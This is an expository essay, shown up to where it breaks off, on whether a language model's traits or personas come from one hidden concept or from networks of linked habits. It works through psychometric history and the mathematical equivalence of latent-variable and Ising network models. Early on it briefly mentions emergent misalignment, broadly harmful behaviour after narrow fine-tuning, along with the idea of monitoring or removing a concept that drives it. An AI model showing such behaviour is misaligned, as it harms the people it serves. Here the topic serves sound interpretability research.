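# Hidden concepts in language models and the equivalence of latent-variable and network explanations

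## The claim that one hidden concept drives a model's outputs

A language model is a program that continues text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers often describe these models in psychological terms, saying that a model holds a belief, shows a trait or plays a persona (a character or kind of speaker that the model represents and acts out). These terms can be used loosely to summarise behaviour, or strictly to mean that one hidden concept inside the model causes many of its outputs.

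The strict claim faces an old statistical problem, which is that behaviours can rise and fall together either because they share one hidden cause or because they directly influence each other. For broad classes of statistical models, the two explanations give exactly the same probabilities for everything anyone can observe, so more observations of the same kind can't distinguish them. The difference still matters in practice, because an engineer who finds a single concept behind a set of harmful behaviours could monitor it, or remove it to change all of them together. This plan fails if the behaviours are many loosely linked habits with no common cause.

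*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) is a typical example of inferring hidden traits from a model's outputs. Researchers give a language model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) describing a persona, then ask it yes-or-no questions about twelve traits, drawn from sets of a thousand questions per trait. The score for a trait is the share of answers that match it, and any trait that scores above 0.85 counts as a "core implicit trait" of that model.

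The score of 0.85 is an average, which means that about 850 of the 1,000 answers lean the same way. This doesn't show that one thing inside the model tilts them all, even though the questions concern quite different situations. A thousand separate habits, one for each question, would give the same score if about 850 of them happened to lean that way.

Some researchers explicitly state the stronger reading. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) defines the "person" in a language model as an internal representation that trait-relevant expressions activate, and says that altering it shifts the model's responses towards or away from the trait. This is a claim about the model's internal workings, and under this definition, supporting it requires evidence from altering them.

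Other researchers claim only that a hidden concept helps predict a model's outputs, not that it drives them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at stated odds. They used some of the answers to infer a single number per case, the model's "degree of belief", and used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, and a version with two hidden numbers did not predict detectably better. They conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what these models do, but they don't claim to have located a belief inside one.

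### What goes on inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each new token therefore depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself has produced. An observable is any quantity that one measures directly, such as an answer, a word in a text or a behaviour score. Within one answer, earlier observables directly influence later ones. Answers in separate conversations can't influence each other this way, so explaining their agreement without a hidden concept requires some other cause, most likely training.

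Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computation. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Many behaviours depend on the same parameters, so fine-tuning that targets one can change others. One example is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. This finding has done much to popularise talk of hidden personas.

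At each of its layers, the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in that space, so that the further the point lies in that direction, the more of the concept there is in the text. They commonly find the direction by comparing the activations for responses that show a trait with those for responses that lack it. *From Representations to Behaviors* makes this comparison within matched situations and then combines the contrasts across many situations.

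Once researchers have found directions for many traits, they can measure how many separate dimensions those directions span. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports an analysis of roughly 240 dimensions of "trait space" in each of three models. Four dimensions account for 70 percent of the variation in Gemma 2 27B and in Qwen 3 32B, and seven do so in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the leading dimension runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive. The traits therefore share a great deal of structure, but it takes more than one dimension to capture it, and a dimension that summarises the variation well does not necessarily produce it.

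### Joint distributions, latent variables and networks

The joint distribution of a set of observables gives the probability of every combination of their values. For three symptoms that are each present or absent, there are eight combinations, so the joint distribution is a list of eight probabilities that add up to one. It contains everything we could learn from passively observing those symptoms, even with unlimited data.

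A latent-variable model explains a list of observables with a quantity that nobody measures. Each observable depends on this latent variable, and once its value is fixed, the observables are independent of each other, a condition statisticians call local independence. In Smolin and Wilder's model, the 16 answers vary independently for a given degree of belief, so any correlation among them has to come through the belief. Smolin and Wilder also point out that if the relation between the hidden number and the answers can be arbitrarily complicated, a single number can encode any behaviour, and a good fit is meaningless. They therefore insist on simple relations, in which a higher degree of belief always makes a given decision more likely or always makes it less likely.

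A latent variable in this sense is part of a statistical model. Calling it a common cause adds the claim that it stands for a real thing that produces the observables. Personality psychology has traditionally made that claim. People who agree with "I work hard to accomplish my goals" tend to agree with "I strive for excellence in everything I do". According to *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026), the usual explanation is that an underlying trait, conscientiousness, causes both answers. On the rival view, the trait is the whole system of interacting parts, so there is no separate cause to look for.

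A network model leaves out the latent variable. Observables influence one another directly, and a number called a coupling gives the strength of each direct link. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, work through a small case using the Ising model, which physicists devised to explain magnetism. Each of three observables takes the value 1 or −1, and the probability of a combination is

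$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \tau_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}\omega_{ij}x_ix_j\Big).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the tendency of observable $i$ to be 1 when nothing acts on it, $\omega_{ij}$ is the coupling between $i$ and $j$, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. They set every $\tau$ to −0.1 and connect the three in a chain, with couplings of 0.5 between neighbours and none between the two ends. Put symptom names on the chain (sleeplessness, fatigue, poor concentration, with 1 for "present") and the joint distribution is:

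| Symptoms present | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.351 |
| Sleeplessness only | 0.106 |
| Fatigue only | 0.039 |
| Poor concentration only | 0.106 |
| Sleeplessness and fatigue | 0.087 |
| Fatigue and poor concentration | 0.087 |
| Sleeplessness and poor concentration | 0.032 |
| All three | 0.193 |

Most people have either no symptoms or all of them, as one would expect if a hidden illness were either present or absent. Sleeplessness and poor concentration each occur in about 42 percent of cases. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in about 17 percent, but they do so in 22 percent, even though there is no direct coupling between them. Fatigue accounts for the whole association. Among people with fatigue, each of the other two symptoms has a probability of 0.69 and the pair has a probability of 0.48, which is 0.69 squared, so the two are independent within that group.

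That last fact is evidence against a hidden cause acting on all three symptoms, because such a cause would generally leave the outer two associated even among people with fatigue. A missing link in a network can therefore count against a common cause, but a network in which every observable is linked to every other provides no such evidence.

### Where the two explanations first competed: intelligence

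In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman reported the correlations between preparatory-school boys' performance in classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and music. All were positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination to 0.83 between classics and French. With few exceptions, they fell steadily across the rows and down the columns of his table. Spearman concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity correlate because they all draw, to different degrees, on one "common fundamental Function", which psychologists commonly call *g*.

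Spearman wrote that a correlation too large for chance may at once be taken to indicate and measure something common to the two series. For example, the fortunes of two people will rise and fall together if both own shares in the same stock. Spearman also saw that a correlation could come from a "more complicated interaction of forces", such as the supposed link between sunspots and the weather, but set the distinction aside as superficial. Spearman's conclusion contains a similar hedge in brackets, "(or group of Functions)". Much of the later dispute is about whether the distinction is superficial.

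Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, is a method for finding a small number of latent variables, or factors, that reproduce a table of correlations. A test's loading is how strongly it depends on a factor. For a century psychologists using the method kept finding one dominant factor in intelligence tests, and many looked for a single underlying cause in processing speed, working memory or brain size. None of these is generally accepted as that cause.

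*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) produced the same correlations without *g*. The paper starts with an example about lakes. If a survey found that lakes with cleaner water also had more kinds of plants and animals, and that all such measures correlated positively, factor analysis would return a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists don't look for this factor because they have a better explanation, which is that the parts of an ecosystem support one another.

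Their model of the mind, which they call mutualism, takes over an equation from ecology. Each ability $x_i$ grows towards a limit $K_i$ of its own, at a rate $a_i$, and every other ability helps it along by an amount $M_{ij}$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_ix_i\Big(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\Big)+a_i\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\frac{x_jx_i}{K_i}.$$

Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, under three sets of assumptions. With independent limits and no mutual help, the final scores hardly correlated. With limits that correlated at 0.5 and no mutual help, which is the *g* explanation, all correlations came out near 0.5 and one factor fitted the data. With independent limits and the strength of mutual help, $M_{ij}$, set to 0.05 for every pair of abilities, the correlations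 again came out near 0.5, one factor again fitted, and every test loaded highly on it. It would be hard to tell from the output alone which of the last two simulations had produced it.

A little algebra shows where the correlation comes from. Growth stops when $x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$. With 16 abilities and all the couplings at 0.05, this works out to

$$x_i=\frac{K_i+0.2\,(K_1+\dots+K_{16})}{1.05}.$$

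Each of a person's scores includes a fifth of the sum of all that person's limits. If the limits are independent and vary equally, any two scores share 1.04 of every 2.04 parts of their variance, which gives a correlation of 0.51.

Van der Maas and colleagues argue that this sum is not a common cause under another name. Two people can reach the same sum in different ways, one through exceptional memory and another through exceptional language, so there is no single thing on which equally able people are alike. The equation also shows that intervening on one ability differs from intervening on a common cause. Raising the limit for memory by one point raises memory itself by 1.14 and every other ability by 0.19, whereas raising a true *g* would raise every ability in proportion to its loading.

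The simulation has a limited target. It shows that mutual help is enough to produce the correlations, and van der Maas and colleagues did not need to fit it to anyone's real scores to show that. Nor does every mutualistic system look like a one-factor system; they mention that if the helping relations form a circle, no factor model is equivalent. They do bring in evidence of other kinds. Test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at eighteen, and the model leads one to expect this, because final levels depend on the limits and the help and not on where a child starts or how fast it grows. (A third account, Thomson's theory that different tests draw on overlapping sets of small components, is older than mutualism and needs neither *g* nor mutual help.)

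### The same dispute over depression

Medicine has clear examples of common causes. In *A network theory of mental disorders*, Borsboom (2017) gives the example of a patient who coughs up blood, has chest pain and is short of breath. A lung tumour can cause all three symptoms. A doctor can find the tumour in the body, and if treatment destroys it, the symptoms fade.

Psychiatry long treated depression in the same way, as a condition that causes symptoms such as sadness, sleeplessness and fatigue, but for most mental disorders nobody has found the counterpart of the tumour. Borsboom suggests that this is because it may not exist. Borsboom and Cramer, in *Network analysis* (2013), describe a disorder as the interaction of its symptoms. For example, worry keeps a person awake, lack of sleep causes fatigue, and feedback can keep the process going. Fried, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016), in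 *Mental disorders as networks of problems*, date the idea to 2008 and the first empirical work to 2010, when Cramer and colleagues found that the symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety were interconnected in data from the general population. This is unsurprising on the network view, because the two diagnoses share symptoms such as poor sleep and fatigue, through which problems can spread from one to the other.

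Many of these direct links are hard to deny. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, note that tiredness makes people concentrate badly, whatever their level of depression. They also cite a health questionnaire that asks whether people can walk more than a kilometre and whether they can walk a few hundred metres. No latent variable will make those two answers independent, because anyone who can walk the longer distance can walk the shorter one.

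The data don't establish the network account either. Many pairs of symptoms stay associated when one controls for all the others, and Borsboom counts this as indirect evidence for causal links. For quantities that follow a bell curve, the partial correlation measures this remaining association. But Epskamp, Maris and colleagues point out that an unmeasured common cause also leaves such associations, so both accounts predict many nonzero partial correlations.

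The two explanations lead to very different treatments. When a tumour causes a cough, killing the tumour cures the cough. In a strongly connected network, symptoms can keep sustaining each other after the event that triggered them, such as losing a partner, has passed. No single cause is left to remove, so treatment has to break the links between symptoms or reduce particular symptoms.

### The warning as an argument

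Carried over to language models, the warning has three premises:

1. A pattern of joint behaviour that a common cause produces can also arise without one.
2. The evidence on offer for a hidden concept in a language model is such a pattern.
3. Nothing else at hand favours the common cause.

Nobody has therefore shown that the hidden concept exists. The argument depends on every one of its premises, so each needs testing.

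The mutualism simulations already provide good support for the claim that the pattern can arise without a common cause. *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?* (van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues, 2017) adds that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis will mathematically return a general factor at some level. Finding one therefore adds nothing to the observation that the correlations were positive. How far this point extends is still an open question. In both the chain of symptoms and the circle of abilities, the structure of the data could be evidence against a single cause, and an exact equivalence holds only between particular classes of models.

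Some of the evidence on language models is correlational, including questionnaire results. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in the scores. That is a lot of shared structure, but it is still a summary of correlations. Even if the scores have a real common cause, it may not be the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) traces most of the difference between models on a standard personality inventory to a response bias.

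The comparison between intelligence tests and language models is weakest for experiments inside the model. A researcher can add a multiple of a direction to a model's activations, which is called steering, and see which outputs change. Spearman could not intervene on a schoolboy's mind in this way, and van Bork and colleagues name interventions as the preferred way to test what a general factor is supposed to do. However, steering one direction may not isolate one cause.

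Background knowledge can favour a common cause, as a scan does in the tumour example, and perhaps accurate prediction in a new domain can too. The claim that nothing else favours a common cause therefore needs the most care. Smolin and Wilder fitted their one-number model on two domains and tested it on a third, and its predictions stayed accurate for the most capable language models. A network account could match this only if its couplings also carried over to the new domain, which would need an explanation.

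If all three premises hold, the claim that one hidden concept drives a model's outputs has not been shown, but it may still be true. The mutualism model undermined the inference from positive correlations to *g* without refuting *g* itself, and a single quantity may still lie behind the scores. Likewise, a language model might contain exactly the hidden concept that a researcher inferred from its answers. The claim that it contains only a web of linked habits is also causal and needs evidence too.

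## How a common cause and a network yield the same distribution

In the chain of three symptoms, the missing link between sleeplessness and poor concentration was evidence against a single hidden cause. If every pair has a link of the same strength, that evidence disappears. For yes/no observables, such a network has exactly the same joint distribution as a model with one latent variable, and a few lines of algebra convert one into the other.

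### Two models of yes/no answers

The Rasch model dates from 1960 and describes answers to a test. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a person answers question $i$ correctly and −1 if not. The person has an ability $\theta$, which nobody measures directly, and the question has a difficulty $\delta_i$. The probability of the answer $x_i$ is

$$P(x_i\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{x_i(\theta-\delta_i)}}{e^{\theta-\delta_i}+e^{-(\theta-\delta_i)}}.$$

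The denominator makes the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add to one. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50 percent, and if ability exceeds difficulty by 0.6, it is 77 percent.

The model assumes local independence, so for a given ability the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Since we don't know anyone's ability, we have to average that product over the population:

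$$P(x)=\int\prod_i P(x_i\mid\theta)\,f(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Here $f(\theta)$ describes how common each level of ability is, and psychometricians usually assume it is a bell curve. Answers correlate in this model because a correct answer to one question is a sign of high ability, which makes correct answers to the others more likely.

The Curie-Weiss model has no latent variable. It is a simplified version of the Ising model in which every pair of observables has the same coupling $\omega$. Kirsch (2019), in *The Curie-Weiss model*, mentions its use as a model of elections, where $x_i$ is the yes or no vote of voter $i$ and people tend to vote like the rest of their constituency. With $\tau_i$ and $Z$ as in the Ising model above, the joint distribution is

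$$P(x)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i\tau_ix_i+\omega\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j\Big).$$

It helps to rewrite this using the total $s=x_1+\dots+x_n$. Squaring $s$ gives every product $x_ix_j$ twice, plus $n$ terms of the form $x_i^2$, which all equal 1. The sum over pairs is therefore $(s^2-n)/2$. The constant part changes every probability by the same factor, so $Z$ absorbs it:

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z'}\exp\Big(\sum_i\tau_ix_i+\frac{\omega}{2}s^2\Big).$$

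The observables in the network depend on each other only because of the $s^2$ term. Without it, the exponent would be a sum of separate terms, one per observable, and the observables would be independent.

### Kac's identity

Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, credit the mathematician Mark Kac with the step that connects the two models. Kac saw that one can replace the exponential of a square with an average of exponentials that contain no square of $a$:

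$$e^{a^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{2at-t^2}\,dt.$$

We can check this by writing $2at-t^2$ as $a^2-(t-a)^2$. The factor $e^{a^2}$ doesn't depend on $t$, so it comes out of the integral. The remaining integral is the area under the bell-shaped curve $e^{-(t-a)^2}$, which is $\sqrt\pi$ wherever the curve is centred.

Now set $a^2=\omega s^2/2$, which requires a positive coupling, and change the scale of the variable by writing $\theta=t\sqrt{2\omega}$:

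$$e^{\omega s^2/2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\omega}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{s\theta-\theta^2/(2\omega)}\,d\theta.$$

The total now appears as $s\theta$, which is just $x_1\theta+\dots+x_n\theta$. Putting this into the Curie-Weiss model gives

$$P(x)\propto\int e^{-\theta^2/(2\omega)}\prod_i e^{x_i(\theta+\tau_i)}\,d\theta.$$

Each factor in the product is the numerator of a Rasch probability with difficulty $\delta_i=-\tau_i$. Only the denominators are missing. Call them $c_i(\theta)=e^{\theta+\tau_i}+e^{-(\theta+\tau_i)}$, then multiply and divide by all of them. The division completes the Rasch probabilities, and the multiplication goes into the distribution of the latent variable:

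$$P(x)=\int\prod_i\frac{e^{x_i(\theta+\tau_i)}}{c_i(\theta)}\,f(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad f(\theta)\propto e^{-\theta^2/(2\omega)}\prod_i c_i(\theta).$$

This is the Rasch model with a particular $f$, and every step is exact. An easy question in the Rasch model corresponds to an observable with a strong tendency to be 1 in the network. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018) write in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* that physicists and statisticians had used or rediscovered the integral several times without noticing that it led to the Rasch model.

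### Three observables, computed twice

Suppose three observables have no tendencies of their own ($\tau_i=0$) and a coupling of 0.2 between each pair. If all three are equal, each pair adds 0.2 to the exponent, so the pattern has weight $e^{0.6}=1.822$. If one differs from the other two, one pair agrees and two disagree, so the weight is $e^{-0.2}=0.819$. There are two all-equal patterns and six mixed ones, so $Z=2\times1.822+6\times0.819=8.557$. Each all-equal pattern has probability 0.213, and each mixed pattern has probability 0.096.

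Any two of the observables agree when all three are equal or when only the third differs. These four patterns have a total probability of 0.617, so the two observables disagree with probability 0.383. Each observable is 1 half the time, so the correlation is the difference between these probabilities, 0.235.

For the second calculation we forget the couplings and use only the latent variable. The identity requires it to have the distribution

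$$f(\theta)\propto e^{-\theta^2/0.4}\,(e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta})^3.$$

Multiplying out the cube gives $e^{3\theta}+3e^{\theta}+3e^{-\theta}+e^{-3\theta}$. Each of these terms shifts the bell curve in front of it, so $f$ is a mixture of four bell curves, all with variance 0.2:

| Centre of the curve | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.213 |
| −0.2 | 0.287 |
| 0.2 | 0.287 |
| 0.6 | 0.213 |

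Together they form a single symmetrical hump with a standard deviation of 0.61.

For a given $\theta$, each observable is 1 with probability $p=e^\theta/(e^\theta+e^{-\theta})$, independently of the others. The probability that all three are 1 is the average of $p^3$ over $f$, and the probability that two particular observables are 1 and the third is −1 is the average of $p^2(1-p)$. The cubed factor in $f$ cancels the three denominators in both averages, leaving integrals proportional to $e^{0.9}=2.460$ and $e^{0.1}=1.105$. These weights sum to 11.550 over all eight patterns, and dividing by that sum gives 0.213 and 0.096 again.

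The correlation is also the same. For a given $\theta$, each observable has mean $p-(1-p)=\tanh\theta$. By local independence, the mean of the product of two observables is the product of their means, $\tanh^2\theta$. Averaging this over $f$ gives a correlation of 0.235. Kirsch similarly writes the correlations of any number of observables as averages of powers of $\tanh$.

### A latent variable made from the data

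The shares in the mixture match the probabilities of the possible totals. The three observables add up to 3 with probability 0.213 and to 1 with probability 0.287. The shares match because, for any pattern of observables, $\theta$ follows a bell curve with centre $\omega s$ and variance $\omega$. We can therefore construct the latent variable by adding up the three observables, multiplying the total by 0.2 and adding random noise with variance 0.2. Given the resulting number, the observables are exactly independent. *Fluctuations in Mean-Field Ising models* (2020) builds its latent variable in this way, from the average of the observables plus noise, to prove theorems.

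Someone who follows the recipe creates the latent variable after the observables have their values, so it can't have caused them. We therefore can't infer from local independence whether a variable came before or after the observables.

The two descriptions behave differently when the list of observables changes. Suppose nobody had measured the third observable in the example. The other two still correlate at 0.235, and the Rasch model still holds with the same $f$. A network of the two, however, needs a coupling of 0.239 instead of 0.200, because the influence that passed through the third observable now looks like a direct link. Marsman and colleagues state more generally that a Curie-Weiss network with one observable removed is no longer a Curie-Weiss network. They also point out that, unusually, the variance of $\theta$ given the answers stays at $\omega$ however many questions there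 are, whereas in an ordinary test more questions give a more precise estimate of a person's ability. If the questions are an arbitrary sample from a large pool, the Rasch form is more convenient because it still holds when questions are added or dropped, though the network may still be what produced the data.

The shape of $f$ depends on how strong the couplings are. With no tendencies, it has one peak when the coupling times the number of observables is at most 1, and two peaks when the product is larger. In the example the product is 0.6. Kirsch describes how, if the product stays at 1.5 as the number of observables becomes very large, the share of observables equal to 1 settles near either 93 percent or 7 percent. This would look like two kinds of case, such as people with and without an illness, although the network contains only many weak links.

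Marsman and colleagues tested whether the usual bell curve could replace the exact $f$. They simulated 10,000 cases from Curie-Weiss networks of 20 observables and fitted a Rasch model with a bell-curve latent variable. The bell curve was adequate up to a coupling of about 0.054. At about 0.066, a statistical test could reject it, and a mixture of two bell curves fitted much better. So a psychometrician who assumed the usual bell curve would see no sign of a poor fit to data from a weakly coupled network, even with a large sample.

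### Networks that need several latent variables

The full Ising model allows a different coupling for every pair. Arrange the couplings in a square table $\Omega$ with $\omega_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$, so that each pair appears twice. The exponent is then

$$\sum_i\tau_ix_i+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\omega_{ij}x_ix_j.$$

The diagonal entries $\omega_{ii}$ multiply $x_i^2$, which is always 1. They add the same constant to the exponent for every pattern and leave the probabilities unchanged, so we can give them any values.

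A standard result of algebra splits any such symmetric table into squares:

$$\frac12\sum_{i,j}\omega_{ij}x_ix_j=\frac12\sum_r\lambda_r\Big(\sum_iq_{ir}x_i\Big)^2.$$

The numbers $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues of the table, and the weights $q_{ir}$ form its eigenvectors. Each bracket is a weighted total of the observables, and Kac's identity turns each square into an average over a latent variable of its own. An eigenvalue of zero contributes nothing. A negative one would block the method, because the identity would need the square root of a negative number. This is where the free diagonal helps: adding a constant $c$ to every diagonal entry raises every eigenvalue by $c$, so we can raise them until none is negative. The result is

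$$P(x_i\mid\theta)\propto\exp\Big(x_i\big(\tau_i+\sum_ra_{ir}\theta_r\big)\Big),\qquad a_{ir}=\sqrt{\lambda_r}\,q_{ir},$$

with one latent variable $\theta_r$ for each non-zero eigenvalue and $a_{ir}$ in the role of a loading.

Epskamp and colleagues carry this out for the chain that served above as a model of three symptoms. With zeros on the diagonal, its eigenvalues are 0.707, 0 and −0.707. Adding 0.707 makes them 1.414, 0.707 and 0, so the chain needs two latent variables. On the scale used here, the loadings are:

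| Symptom | First latent variable | Second latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeplessness | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Fatigue | 0.841 | 0 |
| Poor concentration | 0.595 | −0.595 |

The coupling between two symptoms is the product of their loadings on each latent variable, summed over the latent variables. For sleeplessness and fatigue, this is 0.595 × 0.841 = 0.5. For sleeplessness and poor concentration, it is 0.354 − 0.354 = 0, because the second latent variable exactly cancels the link that the first alone would create. The chain therefore has a latent-variable description, but it is hard to imagine what in a patient would correspond to the second variable.

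In this construction, one latent variable is enough only if every coupling is a product of two loadings, $\omega_{ij}=a_ia_j$. Three observables with negative couplings between every pair can't meet this condition, because the product of their three couplings is negative and would have to equal $(a_1a_2a_3)^2$, which is never negative.

The number of latent variables also depends on the values chosen for the diagonal of the coupling matrix. For the three observables with couplings of 0.2, zeros on the diagonal give eigenvalues of 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. Adding 0.2 to each diagonal entry leaves one non-zero eigenvalue, 0.6, which gives the earlier one-variable model. Adding 0.5 instead gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so the model has three latent variables but the same eight probabilities. Researchers can choose to use as few latent variables as possible, but the distribution doesn't require this. Marsman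 and colleagues add unequal amounts to the diagonal of a larger network and get a leading eigenvector that looks very different, although the joint distribution is unchanged. They advise caution in interpreting loadings that the data don't determine.

A closely related result holds for two kinds of neural network. A Hopfield network stores patterns in direct couplings between its units. A restricted Boltzmann machine has visible units and hidden units, with links only between the two groups, and its hidden units are latent variables. *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2011) shows that if the hidden units take continuous values, the visible units behave as in a Hopfield network with one stored pattern per hidden unit. The paper treats the choice between them as a matter of efficiency. With 1,000 visible units and 10 patterns, the Hopfield network needs 499,500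 couplings, while the Boltzmann machine needs 10,000 weights.

### Correlation through selection

A third mechanism yields the same distribution without a common cause or direct influence between the observables. In the version Kruis and Maris describe, the observables are independent causes of an effect, and the researcher sees only cases in which the effect occurred.

Three fair coins can reproduce the running example. We toss them many times, coding heads as 1 and tails as −1. We keep every toss in which all three agree, and keep each mixed toss with probability $e^{-0.8}=0.449$, which leaves about 59 percent of the tosses. Among these, each all-equal pattern has probability 0.125/0.587 = 0.213 and each mixed pattern 0.096, exactly as before. The coins are independent, but in the tosses we keep, any two of them have a correlation of 0.235. For a general Ising model, the method needs one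 effect per non-zero eigenvalue and keeps a case only if all the effects occur.

Kruis and Maris give managers as a real example of selection, since people become managers partly because of their personalities. Marsman and colleagues note that selection produces negative correlations if each cause makes the effect more likely by a fixed amount, because someone who got the job without one talent probably has another. Positive correlations require selection that favours agreement among the causes. In work on language models, a researcher could select this way by discarding every set of answers that seemed inconsistent. The remaining answers would correlate even if nothing inside the model connected them.

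Kruis and Maris conclude that these are three interpretations of one model. The three do share a joint distribution, but Marsman and colleagues stress that their causal claims differ. Suppose an experimenter forces the first of the three observables to be 1 in every case. In the network, the chance that the second is also 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.617. With a common cause it stays at 0.5, because forcing one effect doesn't change the cause. With selection, the result depends on whether the filter still operates. If it does, the chance among the surviving cases is also 0.617, so an experimenter who overlooked the filter could mistake selection for direct influence. Marsman and colleagues add that the experiment doesn't distinguish a common cause from a network if the observables can also affect the latent variable.

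### Other latent distributions

The exact match with a pairwise network depends on the latent distribution that Kac's identity supplies. Under that distribution, $\theta$ given any set of answers follows a normal distribution whose variance is always the same. Other latent distributions generally produce interactions among three or more observables, which appear as terms such as $x_1x_2x_3$ in the exponent.

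The three-observable example is too small to show this. Suppose the cases come in two equally common types, and each observable is 1 with probability 0.742 in one type and 0.258 in the other. This latent variable is very different from the smooth hump above, but it gives the same probabilities of 0.213 and 0.096. With a fourth observable of the same sort, a pairwise network no longer matches the joint distribution, which needs a four-way term of −0.060 as well as a coupling of 0.179 for each pair. If one type is rarer, three-way terms generally appear too.

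In *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, Bulso and Roudi (2021) derive the interactions that hidden units induce among yes/no visible units. They use a 1939 theorem of Marcinkiewicz to prove that a type of hidden unit that yields only pairwise interactions, whatever its weights, must be Gaussian, the case Kac's identity covers. No type stops at three-way interactions for every choice of weights. Particular weights can still limit the order, since a group of observables interacts directly only if at least one hidden unit connects to all of them.

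There are two difficulties with using higher-order interactions to detect a hidden cause. First, a network can include these interactions too, and Bulso and Roudi give exact formulas for translating any of their machines into a network that does. Second, the interactions may be small. When Bulso and Roudi trained machines on images of handwritten digits, the equivalent networks had mostly low-order interactions. In *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, di Sarra and Roudi (2026) studied machines with random weights and four types of hidden unit. Strong higher-order interactions were rare and hard to learn except with one type, whose response grows exponentially with its input. A pairwise network can therefore be a good approximation even where it is not exactly equivalent.

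### A latent variable always exists

If we put no restrictions on the latent variable, we can always find one. *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1981) proves that a set of two-valued observables has a latent variable that makes them conditionally independent if and only if the observables have a joint distribution.

Suppes and Zanotti's construction gives the latent variable a different value for every pattern of observables. In the three-observable example it has eight values, two with probability 0.213 and six with probability 0.096. Its value determines all three observables, so they are trivially independent given that value. Suppes and Zanotti themselves say that the variable's "artificial character" severely limits its scientific interest. For the chain of symptoms, an even simpler variable that just copies fatigue satisfies local independence for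 all three symptoms, because sleeplessness and poor concentration are independent given fatigue.

The theorem's condition is weak, but some patterns of correlation fail it. Three two-valued observables can't all differ from one another in every case, because if the first differs from the second and the second from the third, the first and third must be equal. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations between pairs of measurements that no joint distribution can reproduce, so the theorem rules out a hidden common cause for them. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, remarks that a test or survey normally has a joint distribution by design, so an unrestricted latent trait can always be found, and that the large literature on such traits had mostly overlooked this. Likewise, if researchers put a fixed list of yes-or-no questions to many language models, some latent variable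 will account for the answers perfectly, whatever goes on inside the models.

An unrestricted network, like an unrestricted latent variable, can fit any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability. For three binary observables, the network has three individual tendencies, three pairwise couplings and one three-way term. These seven adjustable numbers are enough to reproduce any eight positive probabilities that add up to one.

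A good fit is informative only if the model is restricted enough that it could have fitted badly. Suppes cites a 1986 result by Holland and Rosenbaum about latent variables that are single numbers, where a higher value always makes a higher score on each observable more likely. With such a variable, however the observables are split into two groups, no two observables in one group can correlate negatively when any summary of the other group is held fixed. Real data can violate this condition. Smolin and Wilder restrict the degree of belief in much the same way, so their model could have fitted badly.

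## A hidden bias, or each word influencing the next

The couplings in an Ising model have no direction or order in time, whereas in a language model earlier tokens influence later ones. A text might therefore keep the same tone because a hidden property influences all of it, or because each word makes similar words more likely to follow. The same two explanations apply to balls drawn from an urn, where they again give identical probabilities.

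### Pólya's urn and the unknown coin

An urn holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. In this scheme, known as Pólya's urn, each draw makes the drawn colour more likely in later draws.

In the sequence red, red, black, the first ball is red with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second is red with probability 2/3. It then holds three red balls and one black, so the third is black with probability 1/4. The whole sequence has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

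Now replace the urn with a bent coin. Its probability of heads, $p$, is unknown, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If heads counts as red, a coin with bias $p$ gives red, red, black with probability $p^2(1-p)$. Averaging over all the possible biases gives

$$\int_0^1p^2(1-p)\,dp=\frac13-\frac14=\frac1{12}.$$

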